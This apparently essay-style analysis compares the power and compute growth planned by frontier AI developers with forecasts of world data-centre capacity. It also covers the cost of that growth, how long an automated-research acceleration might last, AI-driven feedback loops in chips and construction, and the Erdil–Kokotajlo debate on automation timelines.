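OpenAI and Anthropic each began 2026 with about two gigawatts of power. If both triple that every year, together they will have 12 gigawatts at the end of 2026, 36 at the end of 2027 and 108 at the end of 2028. The table compares the capacity they would have to add with Patel's forecast for the whole world, and repeats the calculation for slower growth.

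| Yearly growth in each developer's power | Needed in 2026 | Needed in 2027 | Needed in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 GW (27% of additions) | 24 GW (48%) | 72 GW (103%) |
| 2.5-fold | 6 GW (20%) | 15 GW (30%) | 38 GW (54%) |
| 2.25-fold | 5 GW (17%) | 11 GW (23%) | 25 GW (36%) |

OpenAI tripled its electrical power in both 2024 and 2025. Its chips also improved, so its compute grew about fourfold a year. If chips keep improving by a third each year, a developer that triples its compute annually needs only 2.25 times the electrical power each year, and two such developers would take little more than a third of new capacity in 2028. Better chips therefore solve the problem only if developers accept slower compute growth than they have had. The middle row is close to OpenAI's plan. The company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. Reaching 12 gigawatts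 would mean its electrical power grows 2.5-fold a year.

Adding another large buyer changes the result more than small errors in the starting point do. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If Anthropic started there and OpenAI started at 1.9 gigawatts, tripling each year would take 85% of the world's new capacity in 2028. Google DeepMind may have had as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Three developers of that size, all tripling each year, would need 72% of the world's new capacity in 2027 and 1.5 times what the world adds in 2028.

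Demand would outgrow supply later in Epoch AI's illustration, in which two companies quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. The two would take 53% of new compute in the third year and need more than all of it in the sixth, which would be 2031 instead of 2028. The difference comes mostly from supply. If sales grow only 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock can't keep tripling, so the two companies would probably run short sooner than the illustration shows.

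The shortage could arrive even sooner if builders fall behind Patel's forecast. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter guessed that the world would add only about 25 gigawatts in 2027, barely enough for two developers to triple their capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) reply in *Datacenters 2027* that 40 campuses due in 2027 and already at an advanced stage will alone supply more than 24 gigawatts, and that builders have 60 gigawatts under construction in total. Most of the 40 have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place. Gerstner's figure therefore looks too low, although the reply comes from Patel's own firm. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also warn that the shortage could move to chips, so a building with its cooling installed may still lack them.

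The International Energy Agency is more cautious. It found that power supply is barely keeping up with data centres, Morales reports. It counts 50 gigawatts at large sites under construction. If two developers tripling their capacity each year got all of it, that would cover their growth through 2027, but only a quarter of what they would need in 2028. An older forecast, drawn up with Epoch AI and reported by Modern Power Systems, had American AI capacity rising from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030. Patel expects the United States to pass 50 gigawatts in 2027, if it keeps its present 70% share of new capacity.

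Developers also have to outbid other buyers of computing power. Patel doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic could buy even 70–80% of new capacity in 2028, because Google, Meta and Amazon may not want to sell that much. Smaller companies would bid too, since at $10–15 million per megawatt a year, almost anyone can rent a rack of chips, download an open-weight model such as Kimi and sell its output at a profit. The two developers would have to pay more than any of these businesses could afford, and the price would rise as their share of capacity grew.

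Demand from ordinary customers is already growing faster than the supply of computing power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's newest Nvidia chips could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a second if they had all run one large open-weight model. The figure depends on how much text the model had to read for each request. Demand was perhaps 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Supply grows 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so even a fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months. These figures may overstate the shortage, because they count demand for small, cheap models along with large ones, and higher prices would push many users towards the small ones. Still, a shortage could develop and grow even if supply keeps to its past trend and no developer has automated its research.

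Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling their own only if the industry more than doubled its capital expenditure every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030. Patel reaches a similar sum from the cost of equipment. At current prices, adding 100 gigawatts a year would cost $5 trillion for servers and networking, and $7–10 trillion in total because builders must pay in advance for the next year's buildings and later years' power plants. The upper figure is close to a tenth of the world economy.

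### How long the acceleration lasts

Dwarkesh Patel told Dylan Patel in August that frontier compute grows four- to fivefold a year, while the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold a year. If automation made software progress ten times as fast, the yearly software gain would rise from threefold to about 59,000-fold (3^10). Compute would have to grow about a million-fold in a year (4^10) to keep its present share of progress. Even doubling the pace of software progress would require compute to grow 16-fold a year (4^2), compared with four- to fivefold recently.

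No construction programme could match that, but construction could still affect who wins if the acceleration lasts long enough for new capacity to open.

| Length of the acceleration | Compute available during it | Developers best placed to win | What orders placed after automation add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a year | Chips already running, and sites about to open | Those with the most chips free for research | Almost nothing |
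| One to three years | Also new data centres, with chips from existing factories | Those with early contracts for chips and power | A larger share for one developer, little for the world |
| More than three years | Also new chip factories and power plants | Those that can finance and build the most | New capacity in time to matter |

Suppose a developer automates its research at the start of 2027, and contracts it has already signed raise its electrical power 2.5-fold a year. After 17 months it would have nearly four times the power. If returns to research are high, its software could become a thousand times as efficient over the same period. Orders placed after automation would not affect the race in that time. The developer with the most chips when automation begins would have the advantage, provided it could divert them from customers. Meta and SpaceX, which Dylan Patel calls the only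 plausible candidates for third place, could benefit because their chips could make up for weaker models.

If the contest is short, rivalry between developers could affect it only if the rivalry began before research was automated, and it has already begun. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count $1.3 trillion of data-centre leases signed in 2026 by mid-October. Some of those leases would have been signed without a race to automate research, because customers also want the capacity.

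An acceleration of one to three years is long enough for a determined developer to put up a building and connect generators, but too short for a chipmaker to plan, build and fill a new factory. The leading developers would therefore fill their new buildings mainly with chips that would otherwise have served cloud customers and weaker developers. The race would add to the world's computing capacity only where the new sites let chips start work that would otherwise have waited for power.

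If the acceleration lasts longer, the speed of research will depend partly on the speed of construction. With returns to research of 0.7, a developer that expanded its compute 2.5-fold a year could eventually double its software efficiency about three times a year. If rivalry raised compute growth to threefold a year, software efficiency would double 3.7 times a year, or 20% more often. After five years, the faster-growing developer would also have two and a half times as many chips as the slower-growing one. Cheap credit, permits and good relations with TSMC would matter more than a lead of two or three months, and China would have time to build up its own chip industry.

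### Whether AI could speed up construction

The comparison so far assumes today's construction times. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) examines what happens if AI also does the work of chip designers and, eventually, of the people who build chip factories. It describes three feedback loops in which better AI improves something that in turn makes AI better.

| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Delay before the gain returns | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room for improvement |
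|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI researchers' work | About three months to train a model, less for post-training | 50% | About 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make chips | 65% | About 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Years | 80% | About 10^5-fold on Earth |

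The loops with the longest delays are also the most likely to accelerate once they start. Software may run into diminishing returns, but twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories, and better robots would add to that growth. For chip technology, Forethought relies on past data in which each doubling of research inputs produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Those inputs included laboratories and equipment as well as researchers, so AI that supplied only the thinking would achieve less. Forethought calls its numbers very rough, and they don't account for regulation or conflict. The production loop also covers only making the chips, not the buildings and electricity needed to run them.

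Forethought expects AI to automate software research first. Developers already have data on their researchers' work, and a computer can run the experiments. Chip engineers often learn from an experienced colleague, as the mirror makers at Zeiss do, and have to test ideas on physical machines. In what Forethought calls the bumpy scenario, software becomes about a thousand times as efficient before its progress slows, and feedback loops in hardware drive progress later. Early automation would then determine which developer was ahead when a long construction race began.

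The three loops favour different countries. An explosion driven by software alone would probably start in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. If it also required advances in chip technology, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. An explosion that depended on building factories might favour China and the Gulf states, which have industry and looser rules.

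Better chip designs could relieve a shortage sooner than new factories could, because better designs need no extra site or power line. If AI raised the computing that chips do per watt by 20%, the 70 gigawatts that Patel expects in 2028 would provide as much computing as 84 gigawatts would without the improvement. Having 10% more lithography machines would add only about three gigawatts a year. Google already uses an AI system, AlphaChip, to arrange components on its AI chips. Google says AlphaChip produces layouts in hours, where engineers took weeks or months, but other researchers dispute the quality of the layouts. Layout is only one step in a years-long design process, and speeding it up does not shorten the months a chip spends in the factory.

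Automated engineers could also get more work out of chips that are already installed. When Epoch AI compared its theoretical model with 111 test runs on Nvidia chips, the chips achieved about 65% of their peak computing speed and 30% of their peak speed in moving data from memory. Chips can't reach 100% in practice, and part of the loss comes from communication between them. But work limited by memory speed, such as long tasks by AI agents, might run up to twice as fast if engineers recovered half of the missing memory speed. This gain would arrive within weeks and help every developer that found it.

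AI has been tested less on permits and power lines. PJM agreed in 2025 to use AI tools from Google to process connection requests faster. Such tools can shorten the studies engineers must complete before approving a connection, but they can't make turbines, train electricians or persuade a town that has voted against a data centre. An AI planner might find more sites like Colossus 2, where xAI reused a warehouse, but each site one developer finds leaves fewer for the others.

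Large gains in physical construction would require robots. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Ajeya Cotra represents the fast view, expecting a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds the rapid improvement of AI itself plausible but complains that almost nobody has worked out how long particular technologies would take to build. The only public attempt it knows of is by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that the system could double in size within weeks. His result suggests that very fast growth in power supply is physically possible. It doesn't cover how a developer would get the first million robots, which would have to come from factories built at today's speed.

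### The case for slow automation

Ege Erdil thinks developers will probably have many years to build infrastructure. An explosion in AI progress from software alone would require AI systems to achieve many tenfold gains with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data, and he doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that they could. His median date for full automation is 2040, as Dwarkesh Patel reports from the November debate with Daniel Kokotajlo. If that means automating all work, AI research could be automated some years earlier. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and guide a robot to fold laundry at about human speed, abilities far short of those needed to build a chip factory.

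On his timetable, few construction delays would matter, because companies could finish chip factories, transmission lines and even nuclear reactors before 2040. But compute could not keep growing at anything like its present rate of 2.5-fold a year, which would make it about 370,000 times as large by then. The industry would run out of money long before that. Epoch AI extrapolated current trends only to 2030, when the largest models would use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025. If more compute drives progress, as Erdil's doubts about software suggest, then progress would slow when spending did, delaying full automation further.

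In his favour, small experiments can miss discoveries that help only at large scale, such as the transformer. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) adds the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the model for each word. Tom Davidson, who takes part in that discussion, still doubts that a shortage of data would stop an intelligence explosion.

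Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that developers will fully automate AI research in 2027. He accepts that today's systems have serious limitations, such as the enormous amount of data they need to learn, but expects these to disappear quickly once research speeds up. His argument works only if AI can automate research while it still has those limitations, since the speed-up is supposed to remove them. Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, has argued for a year and a half that the models are less useful because they can't learn as people do. In his reply to sceptics, he calls it naive to ask why a system like GPT-6 has not already automated all office work.

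The recent measurements suggest an earlier date than Erdil's for automating AI research, though not necessarily for automating everything else. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate current trends to AI that completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. Neither result shows that research would then accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, the claim Erdil doubts most.

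A developer deciding today whether to order a data centre for 2029 has reason to order it whether it agrees with Erdil or Kokotajlo. Erdil's odds imply at least an 80% chance that no software explosion will have happened by then, in which case the new site would still help to decide the contest. Kokotajlo's odds put that chance below one half, but not close to zero. A developer that agreed with Kokotajlo would, however, be willing to pay much more for chips it could have in 2027.
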